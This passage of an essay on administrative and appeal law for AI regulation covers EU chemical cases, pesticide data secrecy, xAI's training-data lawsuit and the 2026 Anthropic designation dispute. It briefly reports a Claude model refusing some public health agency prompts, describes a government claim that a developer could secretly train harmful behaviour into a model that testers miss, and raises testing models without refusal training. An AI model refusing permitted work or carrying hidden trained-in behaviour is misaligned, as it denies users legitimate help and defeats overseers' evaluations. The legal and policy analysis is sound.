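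The judgment removed the classification and the related labelling rules, as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025) confirmed that December. It did not establish that titanium dioxide is safe. The Commission could classify the powder again based on a better assessment, but nine years had passed since the French proposal.

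### Who can bring a case

All these challengers were directly affected by the decisions they attacked, and most were companies. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a person can challenge an EU act addressed to them, but otherwise they usually have to show that it concerns them directly and individually. The Court of Justice has held since 1963 that individual concern requires something that distinguishes a person from everyone else in the way an addressee is distinguished. Pfizer qualified partly because the ban interrupted its application for a new authorisation, a procedure in which it had legal rights.

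People whom a decision fails to protect rarely qualify to challenge it. In *Carvalho v Parliament and Council* (2021), families from several countries argued that EU climate targets were too weak and that droughts and heatwaves were already harming them. The Court of Justice rejected the case without examining the targets. It held that none of the families was individually concerned because climate change affects everyone, even if each family might suffer in a different way. Massachusetts had overcome a similar objection in the US Supreme Court by pointing to the loss of its coastline.

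Since 2009 a person can also challenge some general rules without showing individual concern, but only if the rules affect them directly and need no further implementing measures. A person can instead sue in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice whether an EU act is valid. The Munich microscope case reached the Court of Justice this way because the university was disputing a German customs bill.

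Under the Aarhus Regulation, which implements an international agreement on access to justice in environmental matters, a qualifying environmental group can ask an EU institution to review its own decision and can challenge the reply in court. Until 2021 this procedure covered only decisions about individual cases. It now covers most binding non-legislative acts that may breach EU environmental law. A group has eight weeks to make its request, and the institution must normally answer within 16 weeks. Since 2023 other members of the public can also use the procedure, for example if 4,000 people from at least five member states support the request.

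The procedure gives groups a written answer to contest, but they still have to cast doubt on the science. In *TestBioTech and Others v Commission* (2016), campaigners asked the Commission to reconsider its approval of a genetically modified soybean from Monsanto. The EU's food safety agency had found the soybean as safe as the ordinary kind. The General Court held that the groups needed substantial evidence that raised serious doubts about the approval, and it dismissed their case. They had to find specific weaknesses in the existing safety assessment but did not have to prove that the soybean was dangerous.

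### A Commission decision to restrict an AI model

In the US benzene case, the regulator first had to find that a significant risk was more likely than not, whereas an EU authority can act on a scientifically supported risk whose existence remains uncertain. Suppose the Commission used its powers under the EU's AI Act to restrict a model because it might help someone make a biological weapon. Under this case law, its decision would have to show that:

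1. qualified and independent experts had assessed the risk, including people who understood both AI testing and laboratory biology;
2. test results or other evidence supported the danger, so that the Commission was not relying only on a scenario someone could imagine;
3. the experts had considered every factor that could change the meaning of the tests;
4. the developer had been able to comment on the evidence;
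5. the restriction was proportionate, which means that a milder measure, such as limiting access to advanced biology functions, would not have been enough.

The titanium dioxide case suggests how a developer might challenge a decision to restrict its model. If the model had seen many of the key test's answers during training, its score would overstate its ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A court could annul the restriction because the experts never considered this, without deciding how capable the model was. The developer would have a much harder case if the experts had checked for the problem and explained why the score was still alarming.

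The Commission could also restrict the model against its experts' advice if it answered them at their own scientific level. Its argument would be strongest if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, which would be as hard to reverse as antibiotic resistance. The biosecurity researcher would be in a weaker position if the Commission decided not to act. She would not be individually concerned, she would probably have no national measure to challenge, and the Aarhus procedure covers only environmental law.

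A law could extend the rule on rejecting expert advice to AI developers, so that executives who overrule their safety staff or outside testers must give reasons of the same technical quality as the advice they reject. But the court let the Council overrule its scientists because ministers are politically responsible for the level of risk that society accepts. Executives have no such responsibility to the public, so a legislature could reasonably require something more than an explanation, such as a regulator's approval.

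## The EU chemicals appeal board: technical experts who review technical reasons

In the titanium dioxide case, EU judges could find that the experts had overlooked how the particles clump together, but could not decide which density was right. The Commission had adopted the classification of titanium dioxide, so manufacturers had to go straight to court. When the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) makes certain decisions itself, a company can first appeal to the agency's own Board of Appeal, which includes a scientist. The board can overturn a decision because of a scientific error that is not plain enough for a court to act on.

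### Members, appeals and powers

The board's legal basis is Articles 89 to 94 of Regulation 1907/2006, the EU's main chemicals law, known as REACH. Companies that make or import chemicals must normally register them with safety data, and ECHA can demand more tests. According to reachonline.eu's *Article 89*, the board has a chairman and two other members, whom ECHA's Management Board appoints from a list the European Commission proposes. The Commission's rules require the chairman to be a lawyer and the technical member to have substantial professional experience, for example in assessing chemical hazards. The third member is normally another lawyer.

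The members have been ECHA employees, but they take no instructions when they decide cases, according to a vacancy notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2020). They may not do any other work for the agency.

A company can appeal against a decision ECHA has addressed to it. Anyone else must show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, the same test that keeps most outsiders out of the EU courts. The appellant has three months to file and pays a fee of up to several thousand euros, which it gets back if it wins. *Article 91 Decisions subject to appeal* (2007) limits appeals to certain decisions, including rejected registrations, disputes over sharing data and demands for tests. An appeal automatically suspends the decision, so a company does not have to start a test it is challenging.

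Under *Article 93 Examination and decisions on appeal* (2007), ECHA's director can end the dispute early by correcting the decision after consulting the board's chairman. If the case continues and the company wins, the board can send the matter back to the agency or make a new decision itself, using any of the agency's powers.

### The dispute over a rubber chemical

Benpat protects tyres, pipes and other rubber products from light and oxygen. In 2013 the EU listed it for closer study because of concerns that it was toxic, built up in living things and persisted in the environment. Germany's chemicals authority drafted a demand for more tests, and a committee of all the member states agreed on the final text unanimously. ECHA issued the demand on October 1, 2015, according to the General Court's *Germany v ECHA* (2019). The companies had to:

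1. put one of benpat's constituents in surface water, measure how quickly it broke down, and identify the substances it turned into;
2. run a similar test in sediment if the first one did not settle whether benpat was persistent.

Two companies appealed that December. They argued, among other things, that the sediment test would not work for benpat, which binds tightly to sediment. Suppose a laboratory adds 100 milligrams to a sediment sample and later recovers only 30. The other 70 may have broken down, which would suggest that benpat is not persistent, or may still be there in a form the laboratory cannot extract, which would suggest that it might be.

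At a hearing in April 2017, ECHA and the German authority confirmed that scientists had no generally accepted way to account for these bound residues. An industry research programme had also questioned whether the test suited such chemicals. In September the board cancelled the sediment test because ECHA had not shown that it was appropriate for benpat. The board kept the water test, but required only reasonable efforts to identify the breakdown products. ECHA could demand the sediment test again if it justified the demand in light of the water results.

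The members decide as a group, so outsiders cannot tell how much the technical member contributed. But the outcome depended on what a laboratory could measure, and a court would have asked only whether ECHA's view was plainly wrong.

Germany challenged the board's decision in the General Court. It argued that three people should not overrule the member states' experts, especially since the board decides by simple majority and two members without technical training could outvote the third. The court disagreed. It reasoned that the EU had given the board technical expertise so that it could review scientific assessments. If the board could check only procedure, a company that objected only to the science would have no effective remedy.

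Germany also argued that the board had set the standard too high, because nobody knows in advance whether a test will give a clear answer. The General Court held that ECHA must show a potential risk, a need to clarify it and a realistic possibility that the test will produce relevant results. It found no manifest error in the board's conclusion that ECHA had not shown this realistic possibility. Germany won only on a minor point about a sentence the board had ordered ECHA to delete.

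The standard is reasonable when a test has a known defect, as this one did. But Germany was right to worry about chemicals that are hard to study. If the water test proved inconclusive, ECHA would have to repeat its decision procedure, which first took more than 15 months from Germany's draft to the final demand.

### How closely a board must look

On the same day, the General Court (2019) decided *BASF Grenzach v ECHA*, about triclosan, an antibacterial in cosmetics. ECHA had ordered a persistence test, a study of brain development in rats and a test on fish, and had requested information about effects on the heart and blood vessels. The board cancelled only the last of these. BASF complained that the board should have assessed the science afresh, including evidence that emerged during the appeal.

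The court rejected this too. The board does not repeat ECHA's assessment, unlike the EU trade mark office's boards, which decide the whole matter again. An appellant must identify an error in the experts' reasoning, normally with evidence filed at the start, and cannot simply argue that they should have reached a different conclusion. But the board must then examine the alleged error using its own scientific knowledge, and not only check whether it was manifest.

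The appeal board of the EU's energy agency, ACER, was less willing to examine technical questions. Aquind, a company that wanted to build an electricity cable between Britain and France, sought an exemption from some EU market rules. ACER refused in June 2018, and its board upheld the refusal that October after looking only for manifest errors. The General Court annulled the board's decision in 2020 because the board had applied too weak a test.

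ACER appealed, and in *ACER v Aquind* (2023) the Court of Justice had to decide how closely agency boards must examine such decisions. It agreed with the General Court. If a board looks only for plain errors, and a court then checks only whether the board made one, nobody fully checks the technical reasons. Oosterhuis (2023), in *The CJEU Judgment in C-46/21 P, Aquind v ACER*, describes the result as a "full review" by an expert board. Aquind still did not get its exemption. It lost again in the General Court and appealed again in August 2025, according to MLex's *Aquind appeals ACER's interconnector exemption refusal to EU's top court* (2025).

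A board must also explain its own technical choices. In 2024 the General Court found that ACER's board had not given sufficient reasons for a method of dividing the costs of managing electricity flows (IEU Monitoring, 2024). Neither the companies nor the judges could tell why the board had chosen that method.

### The filter on further appeals

A company can challenge the board's decision in the General Court. Since May 2019, Article 58a of the Court of Justice's Statute has allowed a further appeal to the Court of Justice only if that court first decides that the case raises a significant issue for the unity, consistency or development of EU law. The rule first covered four bodies, including the chemicals and aviation agencies, and the EU extended it to others, including ACER, in 2024.

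The filter exists because a board and a court have already considered the case. A dispute about whether a particular test suits a particular chemical will rarely matter for EU law as a whole, so the board is usually the last body to examine the scientific reasons closely. If the board makes a mistake that is not obvious, the losing company or government will probably be unable to get it corrected.

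### Caseload, delay and results

The board hears few cases. In roughly the year to mid-2015, it received 24 appeals and closed 11 by final decision, according to its chairman's report to ECHA's Management Board. In the 2018 report to ECHA, 24.5 percent of closed appeals had succeeded, 24.5 percent had been dismissed and 51 percent had been withdrawn, so companies won half of the cases that the board decided. The withdrawals are harder to interpret, because a company may withdraw after giving up or after getting what it wanted from the agency. By 2018, BASF and Germany had gone to court over the board's decisions on triclosan and benpat.

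These two appeals took about as long as a lawsuit:

| | Triclosan | Benpat |
|---|---|---|
| Company appeals | December 17, 2014 | December 23, 2015 |
| Board decides | December 19, 2016 | September 8, 2017 |
| Time before the board | 24 months | 20 months |
| Original deadline for test results | September 26, 2016 | April 8, 2018 |
| New deadline | December 26, 2018 | March 15, 2020 |
| Extra time for the company | 27 months | 23 months |

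The board had cleared its backlog by mid-2021, according to ECHA's *Annual report from the Chairman of the Board of Appeal* (2021), but some cases still take long. In May 2026 it ruled on an appeal that the chemicals company LANXESS had filed in 2024. According to Freyr Solutions' *European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) Board of Appeal upholds appeal* (2026), ECHA had demanded a study of brain development under a provision that did not allow this. So the technical board still has to settle purely legal disputes.

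The board's decisions can also affect companies that never appeal. ECHA originally checked whether registrations were complete by using software that tested only whether the required fields contained text, not whether the text meant anything. The chairman's 2017 report to ECHA credits board decisions with helping to improve this check.

The energy board works faster because the law gives it four months to decide. Rumpf explains in *Balancing power* that appeals to it are frequent because ACER's technical rules have large economic effects. The aviation agency's board hears disputes over matters such as aircraft certificates. Unlike an appeal to the chemicals board, an appeal to either of these boards does not automatically suspend the decision.

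### Objections to the board

Almost all the appellants are companies, because ECHA addresses its decisions to them. A company can appeal against a test it considers unnecessary, but nobody is in a position to appeal when ECHA fails to ask for a necessary one. Outsiders can apply to join an existing case. PETA International Science Consortium, an animal welfare group, joined the triclosan appeal on BASF's side, although the General Court later refused to let it take part in the court proceedings. Cruelty Free Europe intervened in a case about a fragrance ingredient, according to a later board decision published by ECHA. These groups broaden the debate, but they usually want to prevent animal tests, so they do not represent people who want more safety data.

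The same companies and law firms may also appear repeatedly and learn how to win. The even split between successful and dismissed appeals is weak evidence against capture, since companies choose which decisions to contest. Two court cases described in the chairman's 2021 report are somewhat more reassuring. In one, a member state argued that the board had been too demanding of ECHA, and in the other, a different challenger argued that it had not examined ECHA's decision closely enough.

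The board's members may also depend on the agency they review, since its Management Board appoints them for five years and can extend their term once. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a gradual change to three main members who are not on the agency's staff. This makes them less dependent on ECHA, but people who serve only when a case arises may have other clients or employers. A permanent board would also be expensive per case, because the board and the courts together received only 25 new proceedings in 2025.

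*On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles* argues that courts and partly specialised boards have limited ability to judge uncertain science, and that transparency and wider participation would do more to prevent arbitrary decisions. One scientist cannot master every field that a chemicals dispute involves. The board can reduce this problem by sending questions to the parties before a hearing, and in some cases it has included two technical members. Openness would also help, but it does not replace a body that can cancel a bad decision.

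### An appeal board for AI evaluations

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that objects to a Commission decision has to go to the EU courts, because the Act does not create an appeal board. The Act does provide for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the Commission to dangerous models but cannot hear appeals.

Suppose a regulator orders a developer to test whether a new model helps untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. The developer objects that the model has been trained to refuse such requests, so a low score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to answer. The sediment test for benpat had a similar defect. A board with technical members could ask whether testers could use a version of the model without the refusal training, which would address the objection and keep the test.

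The benpat standard could be too strict for AI. Testing methods are new, so a developer could often point to a lack of scientific consensus. The General Court also based the standard partly on the aim of avoiding animal experiments, which does not apply to software tests. A legislature could let the regulator order cheap tests even when they have only a modest chance of giving a clear answer.

An AI appeal board would need secure access to the model, including versions without safeguards, and an unchanged copy of the version in dispute. ECHA's board works from documents and arguments, but an AI board should be able to commission its own tests from people with no ties to the developer or the regulator. Otherwise it could not easily tell whether a low score came from the model or from badly written questions. It would also need rules for handling confidential information. Even the energy board's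 four months might be too long for a model that its developer will soon replace, so the law might have to set a deadline of a few weeks.

Copying the chemicals board's rule that an appeal suspends the decision would be a mistake. If an appeal suspended an order to test a model before release, the developer could appeal and release the model untested. The order should normally stay in force during the appeal, but the board should be able to lift it quickly if the regulator has made an obvious error.

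Such a board would review a regulator's decisions. For it to cover a developer's own decision to release a model, the law would have to let it review the developer's deployment justification directly. The biosecurity researcher would also need her own right of appeal. Otherwise she could only join an appeal that the developer had started, and a developer would have no reason to appeal an approval it wanted.

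## Pesticide safety data: trade secrets in evidence that others must check

The chemicals appeal board could find the flaw in the benpat sediment test because it knew how the test worked. Someone who knows only that a product passed a test cannot find such a flaw. Companies often produce the safety evidence for their own products and may treat it as a trade secret, information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. Trade-secret law can protect the test data itself, whereas the deliberative-process privilege covers only officials' drafts and advice. Leading cases on such data in both the United States and the European Union have involved pesticide makers.

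### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

A company must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it in the United States, and must submit test data to do so. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data. It sued over two changes that Congress made to the pesticide statute in 1978:

- The EPA could use one company's data to assess a competitor's application. Data on new active ingredients stayed exclusive for ten years, and competitors had to offer to pay for most other data less than 15 years old.
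- Members of the public could obtain health, safety and environmental data even if it contained trade secrets. The EPA still had to protect manufacturing processes and some details of inert ingredients, unless it found that disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. It could not give data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent.

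The trial judge held both changes unconstitutional. He thought the public needed no data because the EPA's approval and the product's label gave enough assurance. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Justice Blackmun replied that Congress decides how much to disclose, and that disclosure can be "an effective check on the decisionmaking processes of EPA". People can learn the agency's conclusion from an approval, but they need the data to check whether it was right.

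The Court agreed with Monsanto that a trade secret recognised by state law is property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay if it takes private property for public use. Whether disclosure took Monsanto's property depended mainly on what the law had led the company to expect when it submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the law said about secrecy | Would disclosure take property? |
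|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | The pesticide statute did not mention disclosure of safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA could not disclose data that the company had marked as a trade secret, if the agency agreed that it was one | Yes, if the data met these conditions |
| From October 1, 1978 | The statute allowed disclosure of most safety data | No |

Justice O'Connor dissented on the oldest data and would have treated its public disclosure as a taking. The majority reasoned that the law's silence on disclosure was not a promise of confidentiality, and that a company in such a closely regulated industry should have expected disclosure rules. O'Connor's position has some force, because a separate criminal statute already barred officials from releasing trade secrets without legal authority.

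Monsanto could not block disclosure even of the data from 1972 to 1978 and could only claim compensation afterwards. A legislature can therefore usually avoid paying if it announces a disclosure rule before companies submit their evidence, but it may owe a large sum if it breaks an earlier promise of confidentiality.

Monsanto also received permission to sell a pesticide in return for its data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling ordinary food, such as raisins, is not a special government benefit of that kind. A frontier developer that needs no licence to release a model could similarly argue that it gets nothing in exchange for its secrets. A regulator that grants licences could more easily make disclosure a condition of receiving one.

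### What counts as confidential

When no specific disclosure law applies, an American who wants a company's data from a federal agency usually has to rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts confidential commercial information. From 1974, courts generally required proof that disclosure would probably cause "substantial harm" to the company's competitive position (The National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Broadens FOIA Exemption 4 for 'Confidential' Materials*, 2019).

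The Supreme Court abandoned that test in a case about food stamps. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating store received from the programme each year from 2005 to 2010. Midpage's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* reports that the department released the stores' names but not the figures. A trial judge found that disclosure would not cause substantial harm and ordered the department to release the figures. FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) reports that the department did not appeal, so a trade association for grocers took over the case.

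The association won in June 2019, with three justices dissenting in part. Under the new test, information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. This makes it much easier for a company to keep evidence secret, because its own habits help establish that the evidence is confidential. If a developer kept all its test results private and a regulator promised secrecy, our biosecurity researcher could not get them by arguing that disclosure would do the developer no harm.

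Congress can still require disclosure in a particular field, as it did for pesticides. Agencies have sometimes been more open too. A Justice Department brief in the Monsanto case cited FDA rules that made public all safety data submitted for food additives.

### The glyphosate studies

EU law gives a right of access to documents, with an exception for commercial interests. Four members of the European Parliament tested that exception in a dispute over glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. EFSA said the conclusions differed partly because it had considered studies the cancer agency had not assessed, many of which were unpublished.

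The four politicians asked for the studies. EFSA released the raw data and findings of 75 of them but withheld the descriptions of the methods and the discussion of the results. It argued that outsiders could check its work without these, and that the companies had invested heavily in the research. But raw data can be hard to interpret on their own. Suppose 4 of 50 mice given glyphosate developed tumours, none of 50 untreated mice did, and the laboratory's scientists discounted the tumours. A reader judging whether glyphosate was the cause would want to know how the laboratory ran the experiment and why its scientists reached that conclusion.

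The politicians took EFSA to court over the 12 studies they considered most important, and the General Court of the European Union ruled in their favour in *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019). The same day, the court annulled EFSA's refusal to release toxicity studies to another applicant, Anthony Tweedale (European Ombudsman, 2019).

Normally an EU body weighs a company's commercial interests against the public interest in disclosure. But EU law presumes that the public interest prevails for information that "relates to emissions into the environment". Farmers release glyphosate into the environment when they spray it. The court held that the rule covers information about the effects of emissions as well as their quantity, because people must be able to check whether the authorities assessed those effects correctly.

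EFSA objected that laboratories had fed rats and mice much higher doses than people encounter. The Court of Justice had said in 2016 that tests at doses far above the authorised maximum do not count as information on emissions. The General Court answered that the purpose of the studies mattered more than their conditions. It reasoned that EFSA could not have used the studies to conclude that glyphosate was safe for people if they had nothing to do with real exposure. This answers EFSA's objection well, but it leaves little for the 2016 exception to cover.

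### Proving commercial harm

Most safety evidence does not concern emissions, so the ordinary exception for commercial interests applies. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled on how a company must prove that this exception covers its data. The European Medicines Agency had approved a drug made by PTC Therapeutics and then decided to release a clinical study report with some passages redacted. PTC argued that the agency should presume the whole report to be confidential.

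The Court of Justice rejected this, according to its *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020). An agency may presume that a type of document is confidential, but it does not have to. A company that wants secrecy must identify the passages and explain how releasing them would harm it before the agency decides. The Court judges the decision on what the agency knew at the time, so it disregarded witness statements that PTC had submitted later. This limits companies seeking secrecy in the EU much as the Chenery rule limits US agencies.

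cep's *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* complains that the Court acknowledged the danger that others would misuse the data but did not deal with it properly. The danger is real, since it was a competitor that had asked for PTC's report. Still, the company was best placed to say which passages a rival could exploit, and it had not done so. The EU test is therefore much more demanding than the American one in *Argus Leader*, under which a company does not have to show any harm.

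In both EU cases, outsiders saw the evidence only after the authority had reached its conclusion. The EU changed this for food safety after the glyphosate dispute. Since March 2021, early in its assessment of each new application, EFSA has published the supporting studies without waiting for anyone to ask for them, and has asked the public whether other relevant data exist. Companies can request secrecy only for listed kinds of information, such as manufacturing processes, and must justify each request. They must also notify EFSA when they commission a study, which makes it harder to leave out a study with bad results.

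### How courts handle secret evidence

Courts sometimes have to decide cases using evidence they cannot make public. They can limit access to it in several ways, which they often combine.

| Method | Who sees the evidence | What may go unchallenged |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed filing | The judge and usually both sides, but not the public | Errors that only an outside specialist would notice |
| Protective order | The parties and their experts, who may use it only for the case | The same flaw in other products, because the experts cannot warn anyone |
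| Counsel-only access | The other side's lawyers, and often experts whom the court approves | Errors that the client would have recognised |
| Private inspection | The judge alone | Almost any technical claim, because no opponent can answer it |
| Public summary | Everyone, but only in outline | Whatever the author of the summary left out |

Private inspection by a judge works best when the question is whether a document is secret, because the judge can compare each page with the reasons for withholding it. If the politicians in *Hautala* had been allowed to read the withheld pages during the case, they would already have had what they were suing for. But a judge who reads a developer's test report alone cannot tell whether the test was too easy.

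For that question, counsel-only access with independent experts is much better. The biosecurity researcher might have to stay outside the room, but a specialist acting for her could examine the test and question the people who ran it. The court could then publish a summary that both sides had checked. She would still depend on a specialist who could not tell her everything, and she might have to pay for one.

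### xAI's challenge in California

AI companies have begun to make trade-secret arguments too. Since January 2026 a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size and whether it contains personal information. Elon Musk's xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation.

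On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not shown that its own were, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge criticised its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI could have described its secrets in a sealed filing without revealing them to competitors.

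xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. It had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The law remains in force, and the trial court has paused its proceedings. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, replies that the law does not ask for datasets, algorithms or source code. OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance must destroy valuable secrets.

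Commentators disagree about how far *Monsanto* helps xAI. Hattingh (2026) argues in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that no developer could reasonably have expected such a new industry to stay free of disclosure rules. But Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the law also covers models released before it existed, as far back as 2022, which could strengthen xAI's claim. Those models resemble Monsanto's oldest data, for which the government had promised nothing. The comparison is imperfect because pesticides had been under federal regulation for decades and Monsanto had already given its data to the government.

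If xAI proves that the law would expose a real trade secret, California might have to narrow the law or compensate the company. Hattingh suggests that disclosure to a regulator could meet some of the public's needs, and some newer AI laws let developers redact trade secrets. But the biosecurity researcher would lose less if a few training-data details were withheld than if test results were.

### Which AI evidence to disclose

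A deployment justification could rely on evidence ranging from a single score to the model itself, and an outsider could do very different things with each kind.

| Evidence | What disclosure could reveal | Main reason for secrecy | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results, including failed runs | How capable the model is and where it falls short | Commercial, and often weak | The public |
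| Test questions and marking rules | Answers that developers could train later models on | Keeping the test valid | Outside testers, then the public once the test is retired |
| Safeguard designs | Ways around the protections, and methods rivals could copy | Security and commercial | A regulator and vetted experts |
| Details of hazardous capabilities, such as working instructions for a pathogen | Help for an attacker | Security | A few specialists in a secure setting |
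| Weights | The whole model, which others could run without its safeguards | Security and commercial | Testers who can use the model but not copy it |

Trade secret law does not fit security reasons for withholding evidence well. In *Monsanto*, the government could compensate the owner for a disclosure, but no payment would undo the publication of instructions for making a pathogen. A developer might not own such instructions, since the model could have assembled them from published research. The reason for withholding them is the danger to other people, which would be just as great if the developer wanted to publish them.

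Under the US pesticide statute, a serious risk to health can justify releasing a manufacturing secret, because people can use the information to protect themselves. If details about an AI model are hazardous, such a risk may instead be a reason to keep them secret. EU law allows for this difference, because the presumption in *Hautala* overrides a company's commercial interests but not the separate exception for public security.

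A developer could abuse that exception by calling an embarrassing result a security risk. A law could require the developer to give a separate reason for each passage it withholds, as in *PTC Therapeutics*, and let a reviewer with technical staff read the originals. In most cases the developer could report that a model helped volunteers complete 14 of 20 laboratory steps and withhold only what the steps were. The researcher could then dispute whether 14 was low enough for release, and a vetted specialist could check whether the 20 steps were the right ones to test.

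## Anthropic and the US government in 2026: two judgments and an order without stated reasons

While the companies in the pesticide cases wanted to keep their own evidence secret, Anthropic, the frontier developer of the Claude models, complained in 2026 that the US government had penalised it without showing it the evidence. On March 3 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security under two statutes. One court set aside the first designation in August, and another upheld the second in September. In June the Commerce Department also restricted two of Anthropic's models without stating its reasons, under a statute that largely keeps such decisions out of court.

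### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

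In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. It held that the government, not a supplier, decides how the military operates within the law. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not deal with the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

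Anthropic's refusal was also a deployment decision, and the company explained it in emails and a public statement. No law required it to explain, and the lawsuits did not depend on whether it was right about Claude's reliability.

On February 24 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

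### A four-page memorandum

The first designation relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the Secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems. The statute addresses the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage such a system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise undermine it. Anthropic challenged the designation and the two social media posts before Judge Rita Lin in federal court in San Francisco.

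The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He wrote it on March 2, after the president and Hegseth had acted. Hegseth signed the designation the next day.

Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its limits. This would have been a strong reason if it were true. But nothing in the administrative record explained how Anthropic could do this, and the company submitted unchallenged evidence that it could not. Once the military has installed a model, it stays the same, and Anthropic cannot access it or shut it down. To change it, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

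Michael repeated the claim in a declaration to the court on March 17, then left it out of a second declaration a week later. The government eventually told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern". It argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future model by secretly training harmful behaviour into it, and that testers might miss this because AI models are opaque. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could hide something in an update. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference was that the government did not trust Anthropic.

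The government gave several grounds for this distrust. Anthropic had refused its terms and criticised it in the press, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and a commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts from a public health agency. Lin found that Anthropic had resolved the agency's problem and had told the department before the designation that it did not object to the operation. She held that none of this was a reason to expect sabotage, and that the statute covers covert attacks, not open disagreement over a contract.

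Distrust can still be a good reason for restricting a developer. If a company had once hidden a failed safety test from a regulator, the regulator could reasonably discount the company's next results, and the company could contest the accusation. If the company had only criticised the regulator in a newspaper, that would be very little evidence of whether it reported its test results honestly.

### The missing steps and the pretext finding

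Before making a designation, the Secretary had to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He also had to tell congressional committees which measures he had considered. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available, but neither the memorandum nor his six identical notices to Congress discussed any alternative. The obvious one was to end the contract and buy from someone else. In court, the government argued that ending the contract would not stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor, but Michael had not mentioned that problem. In the asbestos case, even the EPA had compared five versions of its ban.

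The department's regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who headed research and engineering, wrote it while still negotiating with the company. He said a reorganisation had given his office this job, but the department had not changed the regulation.

Lin held that the designation was arbitrary and capricious on the grounds set out in *State Farm*. Relying on the census case, she also found that the stated reasons appeared pretextual. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, and Michael produced the justification the following Monday. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court let an agency begin with a preferred outcome, but that agency then spent six weeks reconsidering the question. The US government had also worked with Anthropic for years without recording any concern about supply chain risk, and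 its explanation changed during the lawsuit.

She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them, which violated its right to free speech. She also concluded that they had denied it due process by acting before it had a chance to answer the accusations.

The challengers in the census case needed the government's internal papers to show pretext. Anthropic could point to Hegseth's own post, which accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". A court would have found it much harder to identify the motive if officials had been more discreet.

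The government asked Lin to send the designation back without cancelling it. She refused because the errors went beyond procedure, and because the government had shown no harm in the five months since she first suspended its actions. The August 27 ruling still lets the department stop buying Claude, provided it follows procurement law. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

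### Evidence from outside the record

Lin also admitted two pieces of evidence that were not in the administrative record, though she said she would have reached the same result without them.

One was a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, about how the military installs and tests Claude. Courts in that region may use material outside the record to understand a technical subject, but not to judge whether the agency chose wisely. The record did not cover this subject. The government had relied on parts of the same declaration and had added Michael's two later declarations to the record. The government objected that Anthropic should have sent the information to the department instead. Lin replied that the company had not known the basis for the decision until after it sued.

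The other was an email Michael sent to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on March 4, the day after the designation. Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here" on a new contract. Two days earlier, he had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. Lin could consider the email because the official record already contained significant evidence of bad faith.

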